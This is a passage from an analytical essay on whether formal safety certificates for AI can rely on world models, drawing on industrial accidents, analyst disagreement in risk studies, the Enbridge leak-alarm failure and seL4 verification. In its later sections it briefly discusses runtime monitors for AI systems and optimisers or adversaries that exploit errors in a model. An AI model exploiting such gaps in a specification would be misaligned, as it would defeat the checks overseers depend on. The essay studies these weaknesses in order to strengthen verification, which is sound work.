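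Since Merrow led both studies and IPA sells advice on such projects, the later study is not an independent replication. Two other RAND publications are consistent with these findings. Merrow's *A Quantitative Assessment of R&D Requirements for Solids Processing Technology* (1986) found no improvement in newer solids plants and again linked poor performance to incomplete balances. Hess's *Review of Cost Improvement Literature with Emphasis on Synthetic Fuel Facilities* (1985) concluded that innovative plants typically take four or five years to overcome basic performance problems.

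Some support comes from outside the group. Sutton's *A Healthy Check-In with F.O.A.K. Reality* reports that, in the experience of the insurance firm New Energy Risk, first-of-a-kind projects without adequate data from an integrated pilot plant invariably needed more studies, repeated parts of the design or stalled. The firm admires IPA's work, so it isn't a neutral judge, but it sees these projects firsthand.

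### Why start-ups and faults are different

A plant that often breaks down also has to restart often. A steady-state model of the benzene column is no use during start-up, because the column begins cold and empty and has to be filled and heated. Until enough vapour rises, liquid drains through the holes in the trays instead of flowing across them, so the tray efficiency that engineers fitted to normal operation barely applies. A dynamic model can include these effects, but only if someone builds them in. An MPC model fitted to small moves around the normal operating point will not include them.

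The instruments may be wrong too. Many level gauges measure the pressure at the bottom of the liquid and convert it to a depth by assuming a density. Suppose engineers calibrated the gauge at the bottom of the column for boiling toluene, at 780 kilograms per cubic metre. Cold toluene has a density of about 867 kilograms per cubic metre, so the gauge would read 2.2 metres when the liquid was 2 metres deep. Anyone who checked the model against that reading would be comparing one unreliable figure with another.

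Faults can take a plant even further from the conditions covered by its model's data. Suppose an unwanted reaction at the bottom of the column releases 1 kilowatt of heat at 110 °C, and the rate doubles with every 10 °C rise. The column normally stays between 108 and 112 °C, where a straight line matches the true rate to within about 1 per cent. At 160 °C, the straight line predicts 4.5 kilowatts, but the reaction releases 32. If the column can lose 10 kilowatts to its surroundings at that temperature, the model predicts that it will cool down, but it will actually keep getting hotter. If measurements are only accurate to about 1 per cent, no amount of normal operating data would clearly reveal the error.

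A chemist who knew about the reaction would use an exponential formula and get a much better answer. But modelers can easily leave out a reaction that has no noticeable effect in normal operation. *CSB Investigations of Incidents during Startups and Shutdowns*, a digest from the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), describes a 2002 explosion at a distillation column in Pascagoula, Mississippi. The column had been shut down for five weeks with 1,200 gallons of mononitrotoluene inside. Staff thought they had isolated the column, but steam was leaking through closed valves and heating the liquid, which began to decompose. The explosion injured three workers. A model of the column in normal operation would have been little help, because the danger came from liquid sitting for weeks with the steam supposedly off.

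In 2001, a failed attempt to start a plastics unit in Augusta, Georgia, sent an unusually large amount of hot, partly reacted plastic into a waste tank. As the plastic decomposed, it gave off gas and foamed into the connecting pipes, where it hardened and blocked the vent. When workers tried to open the tank about 12 hours later, the cover blew off and the hot plastic killed three of them. To predict this, a model would have needed to include the decomposition, the foam and the blockage. A model that left out the blockage would have wrongly shown the vent protecting the tank.

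Teams can go a long time without asking about even ordinary changes. Merrow describes a project to make hydrogen from wind power and store it in another chemical. Late in the planning, the team realised it didn't know whether the chemical plant could slow down quickly enough when the wind dropped. If it couldn't, the project would need expensive backup power or a different design. The data existed, but getting them delayed planning by more than six months.

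### How dangerous are start-ups?

The CSB cites a 1995 guidebook's figure that incidents are five times as frequent during start-up as during normal operation. The guidebook drew on a 1992 review of large property losses. The CSB also cites a 2010 study in which half of refinery incidents happened during start-ups, shutdowns and other infrequent events.

These figures are hard to reconcile. If the hourly rate were five times as high in all the unusual phases, those phases would have to take up a sixth of a refinery's time to account for half its incidents. That seems too much for a plant that may run for years between major shutdowns. If they took up 5 per cent of the time, the rate would have to be 19 times as high. The counts also depend on what the analyst treats as routine, and published tallies disagree. An hour of start-up is probably much more dangerous than an hour of normal running,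 but the exact ratio is uncertain.

Models aren't to blame for all of the difference. *Startup Hazards* (2005), a safety bulletin from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body, lists valves in the wrong position, imprecise instructions, lack of practice, pressure to resume production and staff tired from long hours during the shutdown. A perfect model of the equipment wouldn't prevent these problems, but a certificate that covered start-up would need a model that included them, because a valve in the wrong position can change how the whole plant behaves. A pipeline model's alarms are also harder to interpret during shutdowns and restarts, which contributed to a large oil spill near Marshall, Michigan, in 2010.

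### The simulator at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania lost much of its cooling water through a relief valve that had stuck open. The valve was on top of the pressuriser, a tank connected to the cooling circuit. Normally, the pressuriser has steam above the water, and a higher water level means there is more water in the circuit. But as steam escaped and the pressure fell, water elsewhere in the circuit began to boil, and the bubbles pushed water up into the pressuriser, so the level rose even though the reactor was losing coolant. The operators took the rising level to mean that the circuit had too much water, and they cut back the emergency cooling.

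The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) concluded that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. They had done part of their training on a simulator at Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied the reactor system. The Commission found that the simulator could not show the pressuriser level rising while the coolant pressure fell. The training on it also did not include accidents with several failures at once.

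This gap did not show up in the trainees' exam results. Candidates at Three Mile Island had scored above the national average on their licensing exams, and their training had met the NRC's standard. If the training, the simulator and the exam all leave out the same condition, a good score does not measure how people will cope with it.

The simulator had not covered this condition, but the industry had already encountered it. Thirteen months earlier, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox had written about a similar accident in which operators wrongly turned off the emergency cooling. The engineer warned that the same error could be very serious in other circumstances and urged the company to send out clear instructions, but it sent none. The company's trainers also had little contact with its designers. The data on this condition had not reached the people who needed them.

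The Commission thought regulators and companies had concentrated too much on large pipe breaks, the subject of the NRC's cooling rule. Large breaks happen so fast that equipment has to respond automatically. Smaller faults are more common, and they develop slowly and depend more on operators. The industry had carefully modelled the accident it thought was worst and assumed it need not worry much about the others.

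The Commission also ordered a review of the industry's models. S. Levy Inc.'s *A Study of Simulation and Safety Margins in Light Water Reactors* (1979) found that engineers used separate computer programs for steady operation, ordinary disturbances and accidents. The disturbance programs represented the controls accurately but dealt mainly with small departures from normal operation. Many accident programs covered larger departures but described the reactor core more crudely. No single program combined the controls, the other plant systems, the operators' actions and a loss of coolant, all of which played a part in the Three Mile Island accident.

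S. Levy Inc. thought the industry could develop such a program within two years, so insufficient knowledge of the physics was apparently not the obstacle. The firm also recommended recorders at every site to capture data during faults, so that engineers could check their models against it. The criteria for training simulators that the NRC issued after the accident were the forerunners of the maintenance rules described earlier.

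A better simulator might not have prevented the accident. The Commission also criticised confusing procedures, shallow training and the neglect of earlier warnings. S. Levy Inc. found the overall safety of reactors reassuring because several independent safeguards protect even against events nobody has analysed.

### How much of an AI world model would come from data?

RAND's question about balance equations would also be worth asking about an AI certificate. The developer could state whether each part of the world model rests on data from comparable deployments, on small-scale tests, or on theory and extrapolation.

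The developers of an AI system that orders drugs for a hospital might have logs of millions of past orders, enough to model the pharmacy's stock and delivery times very well. They might have only a few simulated cases of how nurses react when the system makes a plausible mistake, and only theory about what happens when several hospitals' systems compete for a scarce drug. The nurses' reactions would affect much of what followed, so having little data on them would be like having a new first step in a chemical plant.

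A single overall percentage could be misleading. Suppose data support 95 of the 100 relationships in a world model, but every path to a serious accident passes through one of the other five. The 95 per cent figure would then offer no reassurance. The developer should report the percentage for the paths that matter to the safety specification. Even this would miss dangers that the model left out, such as the contaminant in the used plastic.

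Merrow recommends that companies keep a register of missing technical data, listing who is responsible for producing each item and when it is expected. AI developers could keep one too. It would make it harder to hide a known gap behind a precise-looking probability, though it wouldn't reveal dangers that nobody had thought of.

The hard part is deciding which deployments are comparable. A new version of an AI system may do things the old version couldn't, and people may respond to it differently, so data from the old version may not apply. But developers can collect data much faster than plant owners, because they can run many copies of a system at once and release it in stages.

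Merrow and colleagues expected a second plant to perform much better than the first if three conditions were met. The second plant had to come after the first had started up and run for a while, its designers had to receive the data from the first, and they had to avoid unnecessary improvements that introduced new uncertainties. An AI developer that released a more capable version every few months would have trouble meeting the last condition, and would meet the first only if it waited to see how each version behaved before certifying the next.

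## Do engineers and operators trust plant models too much?

Some engineers and operators trust plant models too much, but the evidence doesn't show how common this is. The best-documented problem is that results can depend heavily on who did the analysis. When seven expert teams analysed the same ammonia store, some of their answers differed by a factor of thousands. People can also trust a calculation too much or a warning too little, and both happened on one oil pipeline in Michigan. Engineers wrongly calculated that a cracked pipe was strong enough to leave in the ground, and when it burst, controllers explained away correct alarms from a leak-detection model.

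### Seven analyses of one ammonia store

ASSURANCE, a European Union project from 1998 to 2001, tested how much the choice of analyst affects a risk analysis. Seven teams, including Britain's Health and Safety Executive and the Dutch research institute TNO, each analysed the risks of the same ammonia store, which supplied a fertiliser plant. Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002) report in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* that the teams had one site visit, received the same plant documents and agreed on common assumptions. Each team then used its own methods to estimate how often various accidents would happen and how far the ammonia would spread.

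Six teams calculated frequencies, while the seventh only counted how many safeguards would have to fail. For a break in one 10-inch pipe, the highest estimate was 20,000 times the lowest. Much of this spread came from how the teams had interpreted the plant data. They assumed anything from 10 to 900 metres of pipe, and one team assumed the pipe was in use for 20 hours a year while others assumed it was always in use. Lauridsen and colleagues partly blamed the exercise, because the teams had little contact with plant staff and the wording of some scenarios was ambiguous. The teams therefore agreed on pipe lengths, hours of use and numbers of deliveries, and recalculated.

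The spread for the 10-inch pipe fell to a factor of 6, but other estimates remained much further apart. The table gives some of the results. The lethal distance is how far the gas would travel, in a light wind that disperses it slowly, before it became too dilute to kill 1 per cent of people exposed for half an hour.

| Accident | Highest frequency divided by lowest | Range of lethal distances |
|---|---|---|
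| A 10-inch pipe of refrigerated ammonia breaks | 6 | 80 to 3,466 m |
| A pressurised storage tank bursts | 33 | 570 to 3,800 m |
| A ship's tank ruptures | 248 | 65 to 10,000 m |
| A delivery truck's tank bursts | 3,133 | 320 to 2,200 m |
| A truck's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 14,000 | 200 to 680 m |

One team caused most of the disagreement about the unloading arm. It considered four causes: the arm breaking, the truck moving off by accident, a defective flange and a badly made connection. Failure data existed only for the first, so the team guessed the frequencies of the other three, and these guesses made up most of its total. Without this team, the highest and lowest estimates would have differed by a factor of 40. But it isn't clear that this team was the one in error. Trucks can drive off while still connected, and an analyst who leaves that out for lack of data is in effect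 assuming it never happens, unless the published failure rates already include it.

Standardising the inputs didn't always bring the teams' estimates closer together. For the truck's tank, the spread grew from a factor of about 150 to more than 3,000, because one team's new estimate was over 600 times its old one.

The distances varied partly because the teams disagreed about what they were modelling. Some took "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank to mean that all the ammonia escaped at once. Others assumed that the inner steel tank broke but the concrete wall around it held. For the ship's tank, gaps in scientific knowledge mattered more, and the teams' estimates of the share of ammonia that would evaporate from the water ranged from 8 to 60 per cent. The teams' results were much closer to each other where the physics was well established, as for flow out of a short pipe.

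Suppose a regulator had required the chance of an unloading-arm failure to be below one in a million per year. Even after agreeing on the inputs, two of the six teams would have passed the arm and four would have failed it. Nobody knows the true frequency, but when two estimates differ by a factor of 14,000, at least one must be wrong by a factor of about 118 (the square root of 14,000) or more.

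All seven teams identified the most important hazards, and the six that calculated frequencies largely agreed on which accidents were most and least likely. Their rankings would have helped an owner decide what to fix first, but certifying a particular probability requires the number itself to be right.

Lauridsen and colleagues also mention an earlier European exercise on system reliability, which is more direct evidence of overconfidence. Each team's error range for its own answer was significantly narrower than the spread between the teams' answers. The teams had allowed for the uncertainties within their own analysis, but not enough for the chance that another competent team would do the analysis differently.

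### Different users of nuclear safety codes

Nuclear engineers call this problem the "user effect". A computer code for simulating reactor accidents divides the pipes and vessels into cells and calculates the average temperature, pressure and flow in each. The user decides how many cells to use and where to put them, and chooses other options in the code. Two competent users can therefore describe the same reactor differently and get different answers from the same code.

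In one European exercise, six organisations in four countries modelled a test at LOBI, an experimental rig that imitated a reactor's cooling system. The test concerned natural circulation, in which differences in density keep the water moving without pumps. *Interaction of User and Models on System Code Predictions* examines how the users' choices of cells affected the results. The exercise is limited as evidence about users because the six groups used five different codes, and some of the differences would have come from the codes. The groups also made their calculations after the test, which is easier than predicting the result blind.

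The NRC had earlier moved to codes with more detailed physics, partly to give users fewer choices, but its analysts still found a considerable user effect. Training and testing users can reduce this effect. So can rules that prescribe what every analyst must assume, as in the NRC's older method for analyzing cooling accidents. But if a prescribed assumption is wrong, every analyst will make the same mistake, and no disagreement between them will reveal it.

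User effects matter more when regulators rely on realistic models, because the applicant must then state how uncertain the answer is. *User Effects on the Thermal-Hydraulic Transient System Code Calculations* warns that the user's influence could become crucial to that estimate. A formal uncertainty analysis doesn't remove the problem, because someone has to choose its method and inputs too. In a doctoral thesis on these analyses, Kovtonyuk calls this influence an "uncertainty methodology user effect". An AI system's certificate that included error bars could have the same weakness, since different analysts might produce different ones.

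### A crack that passed the calculation

On 25 July 2010, an oil pipeline burst near Marshall, Michigan, and spilled about 843,000 gallons of crude oil into wetlands and a river. Nobody died, but about 320 people reported symptoms and the cleanup cost more than $767 million. An inspection tool had detected the crack responsible five years earlier, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012).

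The pipeline's owner, Enbridge, generally dug up a crack like this one only if the calculated bursting pressure was below 796 pounds per square inch (psi), the pressure used in a 1969 test. This crack's calculated bursting pressure was higher, so Enbridge did not dig it up. Just before the pipe burst, the highest pressure recorded at the nearby pumping station was 486 psi.

Several of the inputs had been too favourable. Enbridge used the inspection tool's wall thickness of 0.285 inches instead of the nominal 0.25. It treated the tool's estimate of the crack's depth as exact, although the estimate could be off by 0.02 inches either way. It also did not allow for corrosion, which had worn away the surface from which the tool measured that depth. The NTSB repeated the calculation with Enbridge's software and found that correcting any one of these would have put the crack on the list for excavation.

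The crack also grew between 2005 and 2010, so comparing the two pressures may overstate the error in the original estimate. But Enbridge's model of crack growth included only ordinary metal fatigue, and corrosion can make fatigue cracks grow ten or more times as fast.

People had missed two other chances to catch the error. A junior analyst at the inspection contractor had classified the feature as a cluster of cracks, but a supervisor changed the label to a single crack. The contractor later decided that the analyst had been right. Under Enbridge's rule for clusters, the company would probably have dug up the pipe. After another of its lines ruptured in 2007, Enbridge began to allow for the tool's errors on that line, but it never went back to the 2005 data for the Marshall line.

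It is easier to see which inputs mattered once the pipe has burst. More cautious inputs would also have added other cracks to the excavation list, and each excavation costs money. Still, a quick check of whether the decision changed with the wall thickness would have shown that the crack passed only because the thickness figure was favourable.

### Seventeen hours of alarms

Enbridge's control room in Edmonton, Canada, had a leak-detection model called the Material Balance System. It calculated the expected flows and pressures in each section of the pipeline and compared them with the measurements. If oil seemed to be missing, it raised an alarm.

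The model assumed that the pipe was full of liquid. If the pressure falls low enough, some of the oil turns to vapour and leaves a gap, which controllers call column separation. This often happens on high ground or when a line shuts down. More oil then goes in than comes out until the gap fills, so the meters can show the same imbalance as a leak. A rupture also leaves a gap, so the software can indicate column separation when oil is pouring out of the pipe.

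The pipe burst at 5:58 p.m., in the last minute of a planned shutdown. Within five minutes, the controllers had several pressure alarms and the most serious kind of leak alarm. The analyst responsible for the leak-detection software told them the cause was column separation. The leak alarm then cleared, as it always did once the flow stopped, and the line stayed shut for the planned ten hours with zero pressure at the Marshall pumping station.

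The next shift restarted the line at about 4 a.m. The leak alarms returned, and a second analyst again blamed column separation. The staff kept pumping for about an hour to fill the supposed gap. By the end, they were pumping oil in at 396,000 gallons an hour, but the receiving terminal had received only about 71,000 gallons since the restart. The operator told a colleague that the line had either drained or was leaking. After the analyst called the alarm false, a supervisor approved another attempt, and they pumped for half an hour more.

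According to the NTSB, those two restarts accounted for 81 per cent of the spill. Later that morning, a regional manager saw no need to send anyone to inspect the line, partly because nobody had phoned to report a leak. He or she was willing to let the control room start it a third time. But residents had been calling the local emergency number about the smell since the previous evening. The control room learned of the spill at 11:17 a.m., more than 17 hours after the rupture, when a gas company worker phoned to report oil in the creek.

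The staff had reasons to expect column separation. One analyst said it accounted for three of every five calls in a typical shift, and few of the controllers had ever seen a rupture. Inside Climate News' *Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice* quotes the pipeline safety expert Richard Kuprewicz as saying that 99 out of 100 leak alarms are false, though this is his impression rather than a count. But even if only one alarm in 100 were real, and it meant a spill as expensive as Marshall's, ignoring an alarm would cost $7.7 million on average. Most leaks cost far less than Marshall's, but sending someone to look at the pipe also costs far less than $7.7 million.

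There was also good evidence against column separation. The land around Marshall is fairly flat, and none of the three alarms blamed on column separation over the previous year had come from that area. The analyst also mistook an unreliable alarm for evidence that there was no leak. Column separation made the software unreliable, so the alarm was only weak evidence either way. Enbridge's instructions told analysts to report that the software was unreliable and leave the decision to the operator. But the control room expected to hear that an alarm was either "valid" or "false", and on the morning of the restarts it heard "false".

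The staff dismissed the model's alarm but accepted its indication of column separation, which came from the same software and had the same weakness, so they did not simply trust the model too little. The NTSB concluded that they gave more weight to the analyst's interpretation than to reliable signs of a leak, such as the zero pressure. The analyst had no formal authority over the pipeline but in practice led the team, because the others assumed that the expert on the model understood the situation best.

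Enbridge required staff to shut the line down if they couldn't resolve an alarm within ten minutes. It adopted the rule after a 1991 rupture in Minnesota, when controllers had also blamed column separation and kept pumping for more than an hour. By 2010, staff had become used to exceeding the limit. On the first restart, they followed a draft procedure that allowed extra time to fill a known gap in the oil column.

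### How often do control rooms find leaks first?

A federal study published in the same year as the accident report suggests that control rooms miss most leaks, or at least aren't the first to find them. For *Leak Detection Study* (Shaw, Phillips and colleagues, 2012), the engineering firm Kiefner examined incidents that American pipeline companies reported between January 2010 and July 2012. SEJ's *Study Finds Flaws in Pipeline Leak Detection Systems* (2012) reports that control rooms identified 17 per cent of leaks from lines carrying hazardous liquids, 16 per cent from gas transmission lines and less than 1 per cent from local gas distribution lines. It also reports that members of the public were more likely to find a leak than the companies' own detection systems. PI Process Instrumentation's *Pipeline Leak Detection Systems Faulty, Report Says* adds that the companies' air patrols and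 ground crews also found more leaks than the control rooms.

These figures don't measure how accurate the models were. Some lines had no leak-detection model, and some control rooms watched only pressures and flows. A model may also have detected a leak after someone had smelled it, or raised an alarm that the staff dismissed, as at Marshall. In joint comments on a draft, two industry associations objected that the researchers had not analysed each incident in enough depth to know whether a detection system would have helped (API/AOPL, 2012).

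Many leaks are too small for these models to find. Shaw and colleagues explain that a model's sensitivity depends on the accuracy of the flow meters, which is measured as a percentage of the flow. The Marshall line carried about 11.9 million gallons a day, so if the smallest detectable imbalance were 1 per cent, a leak of up to 119,000 gallons a day could go unnoticed. A more sensitive setting would find smaller leaks but also cause more false alarms, and staff might take each alarm less seriously. People who treat the absence of an alarm as proof that there is no leak are trusting the model too much, even if it works as designed.

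Shaw and colleagues argue that the industry puts too much emphasis on technology and expects a leak alarm to be simply right or wrong. They suggest independent detection systems, checklists of other possible causes, and training in the physics behind the alarms. They also note that companies strongly prefer methods that use their existing instruments, which helps explain why better methods haven't spread further.

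None of this shows how often operators follow bad advice from a model. Investigators report on accidents, but hardly anyone records the shifts when an operator rightly ignored a false alarm. To measure over-reliance, researchers would need to give operators a mix of good and bad advice and count how often they followed each. One accident and a few comparisons between analysts are weak evidence about operators in general. Plant staff don't trust every model. They often blame the model when it disagrees with an analyser, and some switch off controllers that work. But planners have expected too much output from new plants, and RTO software has tended to predict more profit than its next run calculated.

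### What a certificate would change

A formal proof would rule out faulty reasoning from the model to the conclusion, which is valuable when an AI system writes a proof too long for anyone to read. But faulty reasoning was not the main problem in any of these cases. The six teams at the ammonia store could each have submitted a valid, machine-checked proof of a different probability. Enbridge could have proved that its formula gave a bursting pressure above 796 psi for a wall 0.285 inches thick, but the proof would not have shown that this was the wrong thickness to use.

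A proof could even make people less careful about the inputs, because the word "proved" seems to apply to the whole conclusion. It could also make them more careful, because formal languages require them to write down their assumptions. A team that had to define "catastrophic rupture" mathematically would have discovered that the phrase was ambiguous. But it could still have chosen a different definition from its neighbours, or left out the truck that drives away.

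Ammann recognises this problem in ARIA's 2026 plan, writing that as AI takes over more of the proving, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme proposes software to help people audit both. The software would look for edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, help experts put unwritten knowledge into words, and record where each choice came from. During operation, a monitor would check whether new observations fit the model.

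Some of this would have been useful in Michigan. An auditing tool could have shown that the decision to leave the crack in the ground depended on the extra 0.035 inches of wall. It would have been less likely to find a cause of failure that nobody had entered. A run-time monitor might have reported that the pipe no longer seemed to be full of liquid, but the controllers already believed that and ignored the alarm because of it. When an assumption behind a certified AI system fails, the system should stop until someone has ruled out the dangerous explanation. Enbridge's experience with its ten-minute rule suggests that the stop should be automatic, or that someone outside the control room should have to approve any exception.

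Ammann describes the auditing tools as capabilities the programme wants developed, and gives no test results for them. An exercise like ASSURANCE would be a good test. The organisers could plant errors in a set of documents, such as a wrong wall thickness or a missing cause of failure, then give the same documents to several teams and let half the teams use the tools. They would need to count the errors each team caught as well as compare the spread of answers, because the tools could make the teams agree just by suggesting the same wrong assumption to all of them.

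## Why are plants easier to model than open-ended environments?

Plants are easier to model because they obey known physical laws and because engineers built them to be controlled. An AI agent that deals with people over the internet works in an environment with neither advantage, and some of those people will adapt to whatever the agent does. But some AI agents work only within software that follows exact rules, which can make their environment easier to model than any plant.

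### The argument from plants to the open world

Companies have had trouble keeping plant models accurate, even though plants are unusually easy to model. Many of the places where people want to use advanced AI are harder to model, so AI developers should expect more trouble unless they have some advantage that plant owners lacked.

The companies' trouble is weaker evidence than it looks, because much of it came from neglect and hardly anyone has tried to keep a plant model accurate enough for a safety proof.

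A certificate may also require less of its model than a plant does. Real-time optimization (RTO) needs a model that gets the slope of the profit curve right, and an error in either direction costs money. A certificate that the pressure stays below 1.5 bar only needs a model that never understates the pressure. If the model overstates it, the owner loses some production but nobody gets hurt. But a certificate also has to be right about accidents that may never have happened.

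AI developers may also have an advantage, because AI systems could do much of the modelling work cheaply. So the argument gives us reason to expect difficulty but doesn't prove that certification will fail. We should expect more difficulty the more the AI system's surroundings differ from a plant.

### A column, a program and an agent on the internet

The table compares the benzene column with a program that follows exact rules, and with an AI agent that sends messages, spends money and runs code on the internet.

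| Feature | Benzene column | Program with exact rules | Agent on the internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservation laws | Mass and energy | Not needed, because the rules fix each step | None for beliefs or behaviour |
| Limits on the state | Vessel size, steam temperature | Finite memory | New people, accounts and programs keep appearing |
| Designed to be controllable | Yes | Often | Rarely |
| Measurements | Good for temperature and pressure, sparse for composition | Developers can inspect everything | Messages, but seldom their consequences |
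| Possible actions | A few valves | A fixed set of commands | Anything the agent can write or run |
| Repetition | The same job for years | Identical on every run | Many copies, but varied situations |
| Changes | Reviewed and mostly recorded | Recorded line by line | Other people make them without notice |
| Opponents | Uncommon | Attackers, who must use the program's interface | Attackers, and ordinary people who adapt |

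Conservation laws let engineers catch errors without knowing details of a distillation column such as its tray efficiency. Suppose 10 tonnes of feed enter each hour, half of it benzene, and 4.8 tonnes leave at the top as 99 per cent benzene. The other 5.2 tonnes must then contain about 0.25 tonnes of benzene, or 4.8 per cent. If the analyser at the bottom reads 8 per cent, either an instrument is wrong or the column isn't steady. What people believe has no similar total that must balance, and a message may persuade nobody or reach a million readers. Money is a partial exception because a bank's ledger has to add up, which makes payments one of the easier parts of an agent's behaviour to model.

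Physical limits can make a detailed model unnecessary. If the steam is at 150 °C and nothing in the column reacts, nothing in it can get hotter than 150 °C. Benzene at that temperature has a vapour pressure of about 5.8 bar, so boiling alone can't raise the pressure above that, however dirty the condenser gets. With a vessel built for 6 bar, the owner can rule out overpressure from boiling without an accurate value of U. An agent on the internet has no comparable limit, because it can open accounts, start other agents and write programs that keep running, and each of these adds something to model. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) warned that for a self-driving car in rush-hour traffic, it may be impossible even to define all the variables to be modelled.

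Engineers also design plants to respond slowly and predictably. Suppose the feed to a column jumps from 50 to 60 per cent benzene but first passes through a well-mixed tank that holds five hours' supply. An hour later, the liquid reaching the column is only 51.8 per cent benzene. The controller has time to measure the change and respond, so a crude model is enough. Few open-ended environments are designed to respond slowly to an AI agent, though some banks delay unusual payments and some stock exchanges suspend trading after a sharp fall.

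Plant engineers can tell when a model is wrong or has drifted by comparing its predictions with measurements. A plant has gauges where its designers expected to need them, and most report within seconds. An AI agent that gives someone advice may receive a reply, but it rarely gets information about what the person did next, so its developers usually can't compare the world model's prediction with the outcome.

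The column's controller may have only five valves, each somewhere between closed and fully open. An agent that writes 100-word messages with a vocabulary of just 1,000 words has 10³⁰⁰ possible messages. Most are gibberish, but developers can still test a model on only a tiny share of the sensible ones. They can make the problem far smaller by restricting the agent, for example to approving or rejecting refunds, so that the model has to cover just two actions.

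Repetition helps less with rare accidents. Twenty years of safe operation is about 7,300 days. Even if the days were independent and the column never changed, that would only support a claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that accidents happen on fewer than one day in 2,400. AI developers may do better, because an agent that handles 100,000 requests a day would handle 3 million in a month, enough in principle to support a claim of fewer than one failure in a million requests. But the requests would have to be independent and keep coming from the same mix, and somebody would have to notice every failure.

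Engineers also normally review and record changes to a plant's equipment before the company makes them. The records have gaps, as Firth's team found at Milford Haven, but the people who made a change usually work for the same company. On the internet, a supplier can change its terms or another company can release a new AI agent without telling anyone who maintains a world model.

The most important difference may be that people adapt. Dirt on a condenser behaves the same way whether or not anyone has certified the column. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of drivers who become more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to them, which would undermine a safety estimate based on earlier driving. Attackers are a harder case. If one request in 10 million triggers a flaw, we would expect to wait 27 years for the first failure at 1,000 ordinary requests a day, but an attacker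 who finds the flaw can trigger it every time. This is a good reason to want a proof that covers every possible request, and to doubt a model that leaves out some of the attacker's options.

Developers can give an open-ended environment several of a plant's features by restricting actions, adding delays and recording changes, but stopping people from adapting is much harder.

### Where plants are the harder case

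Plants are also harder to model in some ways. Nobody can see the dirt inside a condenser tube, and a laboratory may measure an important composition only once a day. Some of the most useful experiments are too dangerous to run. No owner would cut off the cooling water to a full-size column and disable its safety trips to find out how high the pressure would rise. If a system consists entirely of software, its developers can copy it, run the dangerous test on the copy and then delete the copy.

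Software can also have exact semantics, meaning that the rules of the programming language settle what each instruction does. The best demonstration of what this allows is seL4, a microkernel, which is the innermost part of an operating system and controls which programs can use which memory. The research paper *seL4* describes 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembler, a lower-level language. The developers produced a machine-checked proof that the C code behaves exactly as its specification describes. For some versions, they extended the proof to the binary code that the processor runs. They also proved security properties, for example that one program can't alter another's data without permission.

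No plant model has a record comparable to that of seL4's verified code. The project's page *seL4 Proofs* reports that nobody has found a functional defect in that code since the developers completed the proof in 2009, despite more than 15 years of testing and use.

Over the same period, though, the developers found small defects in every class of unverified code that the kernel relies on, involving assumptions about the hardware, assumptions about the compiler (which translates C into binary code), and the code that starts the kernel. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what has to be true for the proofs to apply. The hardware must work as the formal model predicts, and devices that can write directly to memory must not overwrite the kernel. The proof that secrets don't leak also assumes that the hardware model includes every channel through which information could escape. The developers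 write that they know this is false, because the proof doesn't cover timing, and a program may learn something about another program's secrets from how long an operation takes. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* describes continuing work on proofs about timing, on hardware models and on a version for several processor cores.

So the proof worked where the rules were exact, and the remaining defects were in its assumptions. The seL4 developers can write their assumptions on one page and check many of them separately. A plant certificate would depend on many more assumptions, including one about the composition of next year's feed.

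AI systems will work in both kinds of setting. Dalrymple and colleagues give eight examples of how people might use guaranteed safe AI, and these would need very different world models. For an AI system that translates programs from C into another language, the world model consists of limits on the program's inputs and a description of what an attacker can do. That is probably easier than modelling a column. A system that diagnoses diseases needs a world model that includes the human body, and one that proposes ways to stabilise the climate needs a model that includes the climate's response to each intervention. The body and the climate are both harder to model than a column, and developers could not try every action on either to see what happens.

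An AI system that writes software can still have effects outside that software. A proof that a translated program behaves like the original would not show that the original was safe to connect to a water pump. The world model has to cover the harm that the specification is meant to prevent.

### Does a proof just move the difficulty?

Ammann, who co-wrote the position paper, defended the proposal in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) and named two critiques as the most substantive: a 2024 essay by Andrew Dickson and a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a software engineer who maintains a widely used program-testing tool.

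Dickson's central objection is that a proof is about symbols rather than the physical world. According to a passage that Ammann quotes, guarantees will "at best pertain only to severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. Dickson's example is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers verified that certain kinds of bug would not make its software fail, but they did not prove that it would land safely, or even that the software would keep running if a transistor was faulty. Dickson adds that a physical model needs detailed data about the starting state as well as correct equations. For many of the worst threats, that data would have to describe human bodies and minds.

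In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argues that a world model moves the safety problem rather than solving it, because the developer still has to show that the model matches reality closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time on direct threat modelling, which means asking what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem.

A proof moves the difficulty to checking its assumptions, but that can be useful. Without a proof, someone who wants to know whether the column's controller is safe has to consider every combination of temperature, pressure and feed. With one, they might only have to check that U is above 650 and that a few similar conditions hold, and engineers can measure U every week. But if the developer still has to show that a model of millions of people is accurate, the proof has saved very little of the work.

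Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the position paper, replied to Dickson with the example of bridges. People have built millions of them using equations, tables of material properties and design rules, and they seldom collapse. If engineers wrote those rules in a formal language, anyone could check by computer that a new design followed them, without trusting the designer. Another reader objected that the rules work for engineers who want the bridge to stand. A designer who wanted it to fall could search for a design that obeyed every rule and collapsed anyway. An optimiser can exploit errors in a plant model in the same way. Omohundro agreed that current engineering practice would probably not withstand a powerful adversary, and wants future models to include what an adversary can do.

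Omohundro's better reply is that engineers can choose designs that are easy to verify. In a comment on Ammann's essay, Omohundro gives the example of machines that make DNA. Hatfield-Dodds had said that proving a DNA sequence safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro answers that a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would only have to show that the machine never makes anything else. The board could still make mistakes, but verifying the machine would be much more like verifying seL4.

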